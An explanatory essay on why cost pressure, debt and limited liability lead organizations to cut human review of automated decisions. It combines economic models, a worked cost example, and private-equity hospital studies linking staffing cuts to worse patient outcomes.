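# When cost pressure leads organizations to remove human oversight of automated systems

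## What human review of automated decisions is, and why healthcare is used to study its removal

Human review of an automated decision means that a person checks the decision, before it takes effect or soon after, and can change or stop it. Insurers, banks, hospitals and public agencies pay people to do this work, and can cut that expense when they are short of money. Whether the cut does harm depends on how many errors the reviewers were catching and who suffers from the errors that now get through.

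Take an invented insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day. Software scores each claim and proposes to refuse 100 of them. Ten of those refusals are mistakes, because the policy does cover the treatment. A clerk reads each proposed refusal before the letter goes out, looks at the medical file, and reverses seven of the ten. The clerk is doing human review. The insurer is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use, as distinct from the company that built the software. The catch rate, meaning the share of the system's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects, is 70 percent. (The software will also approve some claims it should have refused, and the clerk will now and then reverse a refusal that was right. The example leaves both aside.)

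*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a reviewer who acts as a "gate", without whose approval no decision goes out, from one who acts as a "switch", who can stop or alter a decision that would otherwise go out automatically. The clerk in the example is a gate, but would be a switch if the letters went out at five o'clock unless the clerk pulled one. If an insurer lays off a gate to save money, refusals pile up until someone redesigns the process, whereas the letters keep going out if it lays off a switch. An auditor who reads the logs once a quarter and adjusts the software is neither a gate nor a switch, because the refusals in those logs have already taken effect and the audit doesn't reverse them.

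### Four ways of cutting review

The insurer can end the review. The software's refusals, including all ten mistakes, then go straight to customers, and the catch rate falls to zero. Anyone who looks at the process can see that no clerk checks the refusals.

It can also check only a sample. If the clerk reads one refusal in five at random, the clerk sees about two of the ten mistakes and catches 70 percent of those, so the overall catch rate drops to 14 percent. A well-chosen sample does better if the mistakes cluster in files that someone can identify beforehand. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on how organizations run machine-learning systems, favors this kind of selective checking because continuous manual checking raises cost and mental workload. It leaves open which cases a person should see, and the catch rate depends on that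 choice. British organizations also have a legal reason for caution. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, takes the view in its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, that spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

An insurer can also weaken review less visibly by giving the clerk less time. The clerk still reviews every refusal, but with one minute per case instead of six, there is time to read only the software's summary and not the medical file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case review as the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. The catch rate might now be 20 percent or 5 percent, and the insurer's process chart would not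 show the difference.

Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, a branch of the US public program for older people, made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association's *Costs of Caring 2026* (2026). If a reviewer spent one minute on each, the work would take about 880,000 hours, or the working year of nearly 500 people.

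Finally, the insurer can replace the clerk with cheaper staff or with a second AI. A less qualified reviewer may notice fewer errors in a file, even with the same amount of time. A second AI can read every file in full at little cost, but how many errors it catches depends on whether it makes mistakes on the same claims as the first. If both misread the same badly scanned form, the second check won't catch the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends automated pre-checks only as a supplement to the human reviewer, and only for properties that can be checked without judgement. Replacing the clerk with a second AI goes well beyond what the paper recommends.

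Ending review and handing it to another machine both count as removal, because a person no longer checks that class of decisions. Sampling removes review from the cases outside the sample. When an organization cuts the time for review or assigns it to cheaper staff, a person is still involved, but it becomes hard to tell whether they are really checking the decisions.

### Real and nominal review

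Nominal review exists on paper but gives the reviewer too little time, information or authority to catch errors. Under the ICO's criteria, which are a fair working description of genuine review, the reviewer looks at the decision while it can still change, considers the data behind it, understands the system's logic and limitations, and has the discretion and authority to alter the outcome. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither list sets a minimum time per case.

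Giving the clerk authority to reverse refusals also costs the insurer money, because it has to pay a claim after each reversal. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, lists an institution's willingness to bear the cost of an override among the things that oversight mechanisms cannot guarantee.

Organizations' own accounts are limited evidence of how well they review automated decisions, because few respondents have a reason to describe their review as nominal. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites UK government research in which 84 percent of organizations using AI said they check its outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking, and only 2 percent reported no oversight at all.

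A more direct method is to plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the cases and count how many the reviewer finds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, proposes the same measure and a cheaper one, comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A clerk who never reverses a system that is wrong in one refusal out of ten is not reviewing its decisions. Review time is weaker evidence. If it falls while the approval rate stays constant, the clerk may be paying less attention, but the files may also have become simpler. All of this monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers may start trying to score well instead of reviewing carefully.

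### Cost pressure and the private equity purchase

Cost pressure is anything that raises the value of saving money now. Debt does this because interest is due regardless of what happens to patients or policyholders. Falling payments, a short investment horizon, or a rival that does the same work more cheaply, perhaps by replacing clerks with software, can have the same effect. US hospitals face several of these pressures at once. The American Hospital Association reports that Medicare paid hospitals 83 cents for each dollar of cost in 2024, that many hospitals operate at or just above break-even, and that their workforce costs rose 5.6 percent in 2025. As the hospitals' trade group, the association has an interest in higher payments, so these figures are best read as the hospitals' side of the case.

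Cutting human review brings a certain saving in this year's accounts, while the harm from a missed error is uncertain, comes later, and may fall on somebody else. The share of harm borne is the part that returns to the deployer as damages, fines or lost customers. The invented insurer, for example, loses nothing when a customer pays for the treatment and never complains.

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with borrowed money, and aim to sell them within several years. A fund raises its capital from pension funds, insurance companies and wealthy individuals and typically runs for ten years, according to *Profits Over Patients*, a bipartisan US Senate Budget Committee staff report on two private equity owners of hospitals. The classic purchase uses a small amount of cash and a large loan. Miller's *What Happens When Private Equity Takes Over a Hospital* explains that the firm puts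 the loan on the hospital it acquires, with the hospital's land and buildings as collateral, and the hospital must then earn the money to pay it down.

Suppose a fund pays $60 million for a hospital that earns $6 million a year, and borrows $40 million of the price at 9 percent. The hospital now owes $3.6 million a year in interest, or 60 percent of its earnings, and must still repay the loan. Owners can also add debt after the purchase. Prospect Medical Holdings, a hospital chain, paid out $645 million in dividends and stock redemptions while the firm Leonard Green & Partners held the majority. The Senate Budget Committee's staff found that Prospect borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to make these payments.

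In PBS's *How private equity's increasing role in health care is affecting patients*, the reporter Paul Solman recalls the 1980s argument for debt, that its discipline forces a company to become more efficient. Zirui Song, a health policy researcher at Harvard Medical School, adds that private equity firms also bring managerial expertise to places that may have lacked it. But good and careless managers may both begin by cutting staff, so payroll figures alone don't show whether a company is well run.

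### Why healthcare is informative

Researchers can measure things in hospitals that they cannot measure in a claims department. Staff made up about 60 percent of US hospital expenses in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association's *5 Things to Know about the Costs of Caring Report 2026* (2026), so an owner looking for savings will soon consider cutting payroll. Ownership changes on a known date, so researchers can compare a hospital before and after the change. Hospitals and insurers also record deaths, whereas a wrongly refused claim may leave no trace unless the customer appeals. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a study that used records of every hospital stay and emergency visit by patients in traditional Medicare from 2009 through 2019. But US government data do not readily identify the hospitals that private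 equity owns, so researchers rely on a nonprofit's list or assemble their own.

A plain comparison of before and after would mislead, because hospitals also change for reasons unconnected with their owners, such as a bad flu season or a new payment rule. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change at similar hospitals that no fund bought. Say that deaths per 10,000 emergency visits go from 50 to 56 at the purchased hospitals, and from 48 to 50 at the others. The estimated effect of the purchase is

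(56 − 50) − (50 − 48) = 4 deaths per 10,000 visits.

The purchased hospitals in this example started out slightly worse, but this does not affect the result because a fixed difference between the groups cancels in the subtraction. Kannan and Song (2025), in *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold*, used the method on 242 purchases and 870 comparison hospitals, measuring finances from three years before each purchase to three years after.

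The method assumes that, without the purchase, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, but data from the years before a purchase allow a partial check because they show whether the groups were already diverging. Funds also do not choose hospitals at random. Miller reports that they have on average bought financially stable hospitals, which can carry the debt. The estimate is still valid if those hospitals were merely better off than their peers, but not if they were already on a different trend.

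The subtraction isolates the effect of the purchase as a whole. A purchase can bring new debt, new managers, different prices and a different mix of patients along with a smaller staff, so further evidence is needed to attribute a change in deaths to the staffing.

Nurses mostly deliver care rather than check a machine's decisions. Song describes emergency and intensive care as mostly face-to-face work at the bedside, where cutting staff often reduces the capacity to look after people. When a company dismisses a claims clerk, by contrast, the software keeps processing claims and only the check on it is lost. Researchers have linked private equity purchases of hospitals to more complications and more emergency-department deaths. This evidence is therefore an analogy for the removal of human review, not an instance of it. The two cases are similar because in both, the owner pays for staff every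 month and the benefit is largely harm that does not happen.

### Three tests of an accountability mechanism

An accountability mechanism is a rule, liability, disclosure or inspection that makes an organization answer for harm caused by its cost-cutting. One example is a staffing floor, which is a legal minimum number of staff or staff hours per patient or unit of work. Cost pressure affects these mechanisms as well as the payroll.

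The rule stayed in force, although legislators can repeal a rule, courts can strike it down, and agencies can postpone it or grant waivers. A rule that is lifted or waived whenever the industry is short of money is not in effect in the years when it would have mattered.

Suppose a law requires an insurer to have a person check every refusal. The insurer can comply by giving a clerk ten seconds per file, which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) would class as "fictional human oversight". An inspector therefore needs more than the insurer's word. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists what to examine, including how often reviewers reject or correct the system's outputs, their reasons, the time they spend and their training. A high correction rate does not by itself prove good oversight, so someone also has to read some of the cases.

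The third test is whether the rule led to better outcomes than would have occurred without it. A rule can survive, and organizations can follow it honestly, yet it may do no good, for instance if the extra clerks catch few errors or if the insurer pays for them by cutting something more useful. Difference-in-differences can be used here too, with a state that adopts the rule taking the place of the purchased hospital and similar states without the rule as the comparison. Without such a comparison, a mechanism can be said to have passed at most two of the tests.

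## A model of when a deployer stops paying for human review

A deployer that cuts human review saves the reviewer's pay but bears part of the harm the reviewer would have prevented. Economists developed much of the theory of this tradeoff in the 1980s and 1990s, with prisons, schools and factories in mind. They asked why owners cut work that is worth more than it costs, and their answers provide most of what a simple model of human review needs.

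### Quality that a contract cannot specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private contractor. In the model, a manager can spend effort on finding savings or on improving quality. Savings tend to lower quality, and the contract is too vague to forbid them. A prison contract can fix the number of meals a day, but it is much harder to specify when a guard may use force or how good the guards must be.

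A contractor who controls the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the savings while the public bears the loss of quality. The contractor therefore keeps looking for savings until the last dollar of effort saves only a dollar. For society, the search should stop earlier, when the last dollar of effort saves just enough to cover that dollar and the damage it does. Suppose $25,000 of effort saves $100,000 and does $25,000 of damage, while $100,000 of effort saves $200,000 and does $100,000 of damage. The contractor prefers the bigger cut because it nets $100,000 instead of $75,000. Once the damage is subtracted, the smaller cut is worth $50,000 to society and the bigger one is worth nothing.

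A public manager needs the government's approval for any saving, so the decision takes the damage into account. But the manager also keeps a smaller share of any gain, so has less reason to look for savings or improvements. In the model, private provision is always cheaper than public provision, and its quality may be better or worse. Hart and colleagues favor it for garbage collection, where careless work does little damage, and for weapons, where a contract can set performance requirements.

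They acknowledge that their evidence from prisons is suggestive at best. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, but the prisons may have reported injuries differently. At a private detention center in New Jersey, the contract specified what kind of workers the operator had to hire, but the operator still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses.

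Human review has the same weak point. A law or a client contract can easily require a person to look at each refused claim, but it can't easily require the person to look carefully. Review is the more worrying case because an insurer that dismisses a good reviewer may well cause harm that outweighs the saving. Hart and colleagues assume that a saving never does more damage than it is worth, and they set the opposite case aside.

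### Effort follows measurement

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks and an employer who can measure some results better than others. In the model, a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

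Whether an employer should pay a bonus for one task thus depends on how well it can measure the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work well. They also find that an employer does better to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that a bonus for speed, for example, does not lead workers to take less care.

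An insurer can count how many files a claims clerk closes in an hour, but it normally doesn't know how many errors the clerk missed. If the clerk's bonus depends on closed files, the clerk will read less of each one, and a full review can shrink to a quick sign-off without any manager deciding that it should. A department head whose bonus depends on staying within budget has a similar incentive to let review shrink. If the insurer planted known errors among the files, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, it could reward clerks for catching them as well as for speed. Even an insurer with no debt could lose its review this way, although one that is short of money has more reason to push for speed.

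### Harm that a firm cannot pay for

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and firms that cannot pay the full damages a court may award against them. A firm with $1 million can lose no more than $1 million, even if it causes $10 million of harm. Shavell showed that such a firm takes too little care even under strict liability, where it owes damages for any harm it causes, careless or not. The firm weighs the cost of care against its own potential loss, which is smaller than its victims' potential loss.

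Borrowing makes this worse. When a company fails, lenders with a claim on its buildings are generally repaid before the people it has injured are compensated, and the company's owners normally lose only what they invested. So debt makes a lawsuit several years from now less of a threat, as well as making a saving this year more valuable.

One remedy is to require a firm to hold a minimum of assets or liability insurance before it can take part in a risky activity. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if the insurer can observe how careful a firm is and charge careless firms more. If it can't, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the harm and the premium stays the same. This is a problem for human review, because review in name only is hard to detect from outside.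 Both requirements may also exclude firms with few assets that would have done useful work.

### Cheap automation and slow verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply related reasoning to AI. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing power and data grow. The cost to verify is the cost of having a competent person establish whether the output is right, and it falls slowly if at all. They write it as

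cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ reviewer's experience.

Checking a result may take moments, as when a programmer tests whether code compiles, or years, as when an investor waits to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experienced reviewers judge faster but cost more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, the hardest work becomes more expensive to verify.

In this model, a firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker. It verifies the result only when verification costs less than the firm's budget for it, which is the most the firm will pay to avoid a failure. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". Firms automate these tasks anyway and leave the output unchecked, which is rational for them because a failure would cost them less than verification, and other people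 bear the rest of the risk. The verification budget rises with the firm's liability and is at its minimum when the firm has none. It also rises with the amount of work the firm automates, and falls as the system becomes better aligned with what people want from it.

The conclusion depends on verification staying slow, but for some tasks it is already fast. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples where checking an answer is far easier than finding it. They also present their account of over-deployment as a sketch, with the full formal treatment still to come. However, the central mechanism requires only that someone other than the firm bears much of the harm. Shavell relies on the same condition, as do Hart and colleagues.

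Firms may also keep people for a reason unrelated to liability. Good accuracy from AI can be fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that a firm minimizing its costs will therefore often let AI do part of a task and pay people to do the rest, and they expect this to last. They applied their model to 420 tasks in 263 occupations that involve interpreting what a person sees, and took the required accuracy from a survey of workers and experts. For individual firms, only about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks was worth automating, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

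This result protects reviewers less than it may seem to. Much of the cost of a better system is fixed, so the cost per decision falls as the number of decisions rises. Spending $2 million to halve a system's error rate costs $20 per decision for a firm that makes 100,000 decisions, but 20 cents for a provider that sells 10 million. Li and colleagues find that sharing an AI service across firms makes many more tasks worth automating, and that firms that adopt one typically leave only a small part of the task to people. A firm that pays for only a fraction of its errors may also settle for less accuracy than the surveyed experts would accept. The people in this model also finish the work that the AI cannot do, rather than check what it has done.

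Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, compare the costs of a human and an AI, including the risks each poses to the organization. The risks of AI are unreliable output, rule breaches and reputational damage. Unless a rule sets a minimum human share, the whole task goes to whichever is cheaper, so a small change in cost can shift all of it from one to the other.

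### An illustrative model

The following model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It puts the deployer's cost per decision at

cost = c + x·p·(1 − d)·L

where c is the cost of reviewing one decision, p is the system's error rate, d is the catch rate, and L is the harm from an error that nobody catches. The deployer bears only part of this harm, and bears it late, so the model multiplies the harm by

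x = s/(1 + r)^t.

Here s is the share of the harm that the deployer bears, t is the number of years before the deployer bears it, and r is the yearly rate at which the deployer discounts future costs. An owner who discounts at 25 percent treats a bill of $125 due next year like one of $100 due today. Debt and a plan to sell soon both raise r.

Suppose the system gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong and each uncaught error does $2,000 of harm. Without review, the average harm is $40 per decision, and the deployer bears 30 percent of it three years later. A full review costs $4 and catches half the errors, while a quick sign-off costs $0.40 and catches 5 percent.

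One owner has little debt and discounts at 8 percent, so x is 0.3/1.08³, or about 0.238. With full review, this owner pays $4 for the reviewer and 0.238 × $20 for the errors that get through, a total of $8.76. The other owner is deep in debt and discounts at 25 percent, so x is about 0.154. The last column of the table shows the total harm, undiscounted, whoever bears it.

| Form of review | Owner discounting at 8% | Indebted owner discounting at 25% | All harm counted (x = 1) |
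|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | $8.76 | $7.07 | $24.00 |
| Quick sign-off | $9.45 | $6.24 | $38.40 |
| No review | $9.53 | $6.14 | $40.00 |

The two owners have the same software, reviewers and legal exposure, and differ only in how much they value money now. The owner with little debt keeps full review, while the indebted owner removes it and gains 93 cents per decision. Counting everyone affected, removing review saves $4 and does $20 of harm.

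Full review pays for itself when x·p·d·L is greater than c. In the example, x must be above 0.2, which requires the owner to discount at less than about 14.5 percent. Factors other than debt can also push x below 0.2. Even an owner with little debt would remove the review if the deployer bore 20 percent of the harm instead of 30. That owner would also remove it if they had a 10 percent chance each year of going out of business and never paying, as in Shavell's problem, because x would drop from 0.238 to 0.174. But if the deployer bore its share of the harm after one year instead of three, x would be 0.24 for the indebted owner, who would then keep the reviewers.

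Removal is attractive to the deployer but harmful overall when

x·p·d·L < c < p·d·L.

For the indebted owner, this covers any full review that costs between $3.07 and $20. The range narrows as x approaches 1.

### A penalty and a second AI

Now suppose a law requires a human in the process, and a deployer without one faces an expected penalty of $3 per decision (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught). Having no review now costs the indebted owner $9.14. Full review would cost $7.07 and the quick sign-off $6.24, so the owner chooses the sign-off. The law has put a person back into the process and raised the catch rate from zero to 5 percent.

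Without the penalty, neither owner would choose the sign-off, since its only advantage is that it satisfies the law. It costs the same per error caught as full review, so an owner who finds it worthwhile to catch errors will pay for full review. If the $3 penalty instead applied to any deployer that caught fewer than 40 percent of the test errors an inspector planted, the sign-off would cost $9.24 and the indebted owner would go back to full review.

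Now suppose there is no penalty and both owners can replace the reviewer with a second AI that costs $0.05 per decision and catches 30 percent of the errors. This option costs the owner with little debt $6.72 and the indebted owner $4.35, and both prefer it to every option in the table. If the choice is between the human and the second AI, an owner keeps human review only when x exceeds about 0.49, up from 0.20 before. With a three-year delay, an owner discounting at 8 percent would have to bear 62 percent of the harm to keep the human, and one discounting at 25 percent would have to bear 96 percent. When all harm is counted, full human review is still better, at $24 compared with $28.05 for the second AI.

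A deployer could also use both checks. If the human catches half of what the second AI misses, the combination costs $18.05 with all harm counted, less than either check alone. Adding the human is then worthwhile for the owner once x exceeds about 0.29, but x is lower than that for both owners in the example. If the $3 penalty for having no human also applied, the indebted owner's cheapest option would be the second AI followed by a quick human sign-off, at about $4.54.

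### When removal is right for everyone

Removing review does no net harm if the review costs more than the harm it prevents. A $4 review that catches half the errors meets this condition when the system's error rate is below 0.4 percent. At 0.3 percent, the total cost per decision, including all harm, is $7 with full review and $6 with no review. If the second AI is available, using it has a lower total cost than human review at any error rate below about 1 percent.

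Both owners would stop paying for review before then. Ignoring the second AI, the indebted owner removes review at any error rate below 2.6 percent, and the owner with little debt removes it below about 1.7 percent. As software improves, it therefore passes through a stage where removing review benefits the deployer but still does net harm. It may later reach a stage where removal is right for everyone. An owner's debts don't show which stage the software is in, because that depends on the error rate, the catch rate, the harm per error and the price of the review.

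Poor performance by a reviewer can also justify removing them. A reviewer who costs $4 per decision but catches only 5 percent of errors prevents $2 of harm per decision, so removing that reviewer leaves people better off overall. If the reviewer catches so few errors because of a lack of time, finding that out would be better still.

### What the model leaves out

Reviewers also change decisions that were right. In the example, 98 percent of decisions are right before review, so even a low rate of wrong corrections adds up. If reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of the correct decisions, and each mistake does $2,000 of harm, full review costs $43.60 per decision, including harm, which is more than having no review. At half that rate, the cost would be $33.80 and review would still be worthwhile.

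The second AI's catch rate is also uncertain, since it may make the same errors as the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI check can make more of the output look verified while the output becomes less reliable. If the true catch rate is 10 percent instead of 30, the total cost, counting all harm, rises to $36.05, far above the $24 for human review. Yet the second AI would still be the cheapest option for both owners, at $8.62 and $5.58, so neither would have much reason to check its true catch rate.

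The model also holds the reviewers' skill constant. In the account by Catalini and colleagues, people gain experience from hands-on work and simulated practice, and lose it over time. If automation halves the hands-on work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and at a given wage the cost to verify doubles. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is consistent with their argument, but employment figures do not measure the ability to catch errors. If the argument is right, a deployer that drops its reviewers may not be able to find equally good ones when it needs them again.

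### Conditions for removal

The model predicts that a deployer is more likely to end human review, or to replace it with a weaker check, under these conditions:

- The deployer bears little of the harm, because the people affected seldom complain or sue, or because it could not pay them.
- The harm comes back to the deployer late, or debt or a planned sale makes the owner value money now.
- The reviewers catch few errors, or nobody measures how many they catch.
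- The system makes few errors, or its errors do little harm. In this case removal may be right for everyone.
- A much cheaper check, such as a second AI, catches some of the errors.
- No rule makes it expensive to have no reviewer. If a rule requires a person but sets no standard for the catch rate, the likely result is a quick sign-off.

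## The view that indebted owners cut staff whose value is hard to see

An owner with large debts needs cash to pay interest. The owner usually can't renegotiate the loan or the prices Medicare pays, but can cut staff. If the resulting harm is hard to see, the owner has little reason to stop. Several researchers who study private equity in US healthcare explain a rise in patient deaths this way. Their studies come closest to testing whether real owners behave like the indebted owner in the model.

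Song, the Harvard researcher, describes staffing cuts as a common way for funds to generate returns. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied nursing homes, where the incentive to cut staff may be stronger. They note that nursing staff make up about half of a home's operating costs. Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, and Medicare both pay a fixed daily rate regardless of the quality of care. A home that cuts an aide's hours saves the wages and loses no revenue unless patients stop coming.

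The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, took up the argument in a May 2026 position paper. In the college's *ACP says increased oversight of private equity in health care is needed* (2026), its president, Jan Carney, contrasts the long-term goals of healthcare with private equity's need for short-term returns. The college wants funds to disclose patients' experiences and outcomes. It also wants regulators to prevent excessive reliance on non-physician clinicians without a doctor's involvement. Such reliance resembles replacing a claims clerk with a cheaper one. According to AJMC's *Private Equity Oversight Gaps Threaten Patient Safety, ACP Warns* (2026), federal antitrust review is mandatory only for deals above $111.4 million, and most private equity purchases in healthcare are smaller.

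The college represents doctors, who have an interest in keeping control of clinical decisions, but its claims about harm are fairly cautious. It refers to "some evidence" of worse outcomes "in certain settings" and asks for research on whether private equity could expand care in rural areas.

### Emergency departments after a purchase

The most direct evidence comes from *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition*, which Sneha Kannan, Song and three colleagues published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in September 2025. Using records from 2009 through 2019, they compared 49 hospitals that private equity funds bought between 2010 and 2017 with 293 similar hospitals that no fund bought. Miller reports that the purchased hospitals had more than 1 million emergency visits and 121,000 intensive-care stays, and that the others had over 6 million visits and 760,000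 stays.

The team measured salaries per inpatient bed day, which adjusts for hospital size. The dollar figures below come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Staffing and clinical impacts of private equity acquisition of hospitals*. The last column shows the adjusted difference between the two groups' changes, as a percentage of the purchased hospitals' initial spending.

| Salaries per inpatient bed day | Purchased hospitals, before and after | Comparison hospitals, before and after | Relative change |
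|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | $69.37, $65.96 | $81.59, $89.03 | −18.2% |
| Intensive care | $53.25, $48.90 | $57.53, $60.39 | −15.9% |
| Whole hospital | $1,057, $994 | $1,249, $1,344 | −16.6% |

Purchased hospitals cut emergency salaries by about 5 percent, while the other hospitals raised theirs by 9 percent. About two-thirds of the unadjusted gap comes from growth at the other hospitals. An owner can weaken a department considerably by not matching that growth, without laying off many people.

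Full-time staff across the whole hospital fell from 13.9 to 13.1 per 1,000 available bed days, according to Thom, an emergency physician who summarized the study. Relative to the comparison hospitals, staffing fell 11.6 percent. Salary spending fell by more than the number of employees, which suggests that the hospitals also paid less per person or hired lower-paid staff.

Before the purchases, 52 of every 10,000 emergency visits by Medicare patients at these hospitals ended in death. Afterwards, the death rate was seven per 10,000 visits higher than expected from the comparison hospitals' record, a rise of 13 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.8 to 12.3 extra deaths per 10,000 visits, so the data are good evidence of a rise but leave its size uncertain.

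Neither struggling hospitals nor sicker patients seem to explain the result. The purchased hospitals were in no greater financial distress beforehand and had no worse clinical performance, according to Medical Economics' *Study: Less staff, greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments*. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no clear change in the observable characteristics of the emergency patients. The study covers only traditional Medicare patients. It also doesn't compare private equity with other kinds of buyer, so some of the effect could follow from any change of owner.

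A rough calculation shows why a hospital's managers might never notice such an increase. The purchased hospitals averaged about 20,000 Medicare emergency visits each over the study period, or perhaps 3,500 a year. At the original rate, about 18 of those visits would end in death. Seven more deaths per 10,000 visits would add two or three deaths a year, but chance alone typically moves a count of 18 up or down by about four. The savings on salaries appear in each hospital's accounts every month, while the extra deaths become visible only when someone pools dozens of hospitals and compares them with hundreds of others.

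### What the intensive-care result does to the argument

Spending on intensive-care salaries fell by 16 percent, nearly as much as spending on emergency salaries, yet the team found no significant change in deaths among intensive-care patients in hospital, within 7 days or within 30 days. The cut in emergency staff therefore may not have caused the additional deaths in the emergency department.

Kannan and Song's team suggest that a hospital with fewer intensive-care staff can keep fewer intensive-care beds open, so critically ill patients wait in the emergency department. Some may die there and be counted as emergency deaths. If so, the intensive-care cut did harm that showed up in the emergency department's figures, and emergency staffing was responsible for only part of the increase in deaths there. Deaths from a shortage of beds would be a weaker parallel to the removal of a claims clerk,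 which does harm through uncaught errors.

The mix of intensive-care patients may also have changed. Purchased hospitals transferred more of these patients elsewhere, by about half a percentage point, and kept them in intensive care for less time. If the sickest patients no longer got a bed, those who did would have been healthier on average, and care could have worsened without raising the death rate. Transfers after admission are less likely to explain an unchanged death rate, because 30-day death counts normally include patients who die at another hospital.

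The reported results don't directly support either explanation. A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a modest rise in deaths, but it doesn't support the claim that the cut did harm. The researchers write that staffing reductions may "compromise the ability of a hospital to provide care", and they reject the idea that hospitals delivered the same care more efficiently. The evidence favors their reading for emergency departments, but greater efficiency remains possible for intensive care.

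### Falls and infections

An earlier study, *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023), counted falls, infections, pressure ulcers and other problems that began during a hospital stay. Staff often prevent such harm by noticing something in time, which makes this study closer to the case of a reviewer. It compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 others, using about 4.8 million stays by Medicare patients.

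After a purchase, these events rose by 25.4 percent relative to the comparison hospitals, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27 percent. Infections from central lines, which are tubes in large veins, rose by 38 percent even though the purchased hospitals placed 16 percent fewer lines. Infections after certain operations doubled, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000, but there were too few operations to rule out chance.

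Deaths in hospital fell slightly at the purchased hospitals, but the difference disappeared by 30 days after discharge. Kannan and colleagues think the mix of patients may explain the fall. Medicare patients at purchased hospitals became slightly younger, and fewer of them also qualified for Medicaid. The hospitals also transferred 12 percent more patients to other hospitals, and 36 percent more patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthier patients should have had fewer falls and infections, so the rise in both is more worrying.

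Medicare was already reducing payments to hospitals that performed badly on these measures, so hospitals bore some of the harm as lost revenue. Adverse events still rose. In the model's terms, the share of harm that hospitals bore was above zero but evidently too small or too delayed to prevent the increase.

Kannan and colleagues did not measure staffing. They cite other research in which such events depended on the number and type of nurses, and evidence that funds cut staff elsewhere. They also list other possible explanations, including less experienced clinicians, changes in technique and sicker patients. Two years later, the *Annals* study found staffing cuts at a similar group of hospitals. This strengthens the staffing explanation, but the study did not test whether the cuts caused the events.

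Patients may notice thinner staffing before it appears in death rates. In a separate study, patients at hospitals bought by private equity firms reported a worse experience of care and less responsive staff than patients at other hospitals, according to *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025), a report from the Boston hospital BIDMC. The gap widened with each year after the purchase. Other hospital studies are more mixed. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* found fewer deaths among heart-attack patients, and *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023) found that the number of core medical workers eventually recovered.

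### Nursing homes and the choice of patients

Gupta and colleagues studied 1,674 nursing homes that funds bought in 128 deals, and compared them with other for-profit homes. Their main sample has 4.2 million Medicare patients, most of whom stayed a few weeks to recover after hospital treatment. Between a sixth and a fifth of the patients died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

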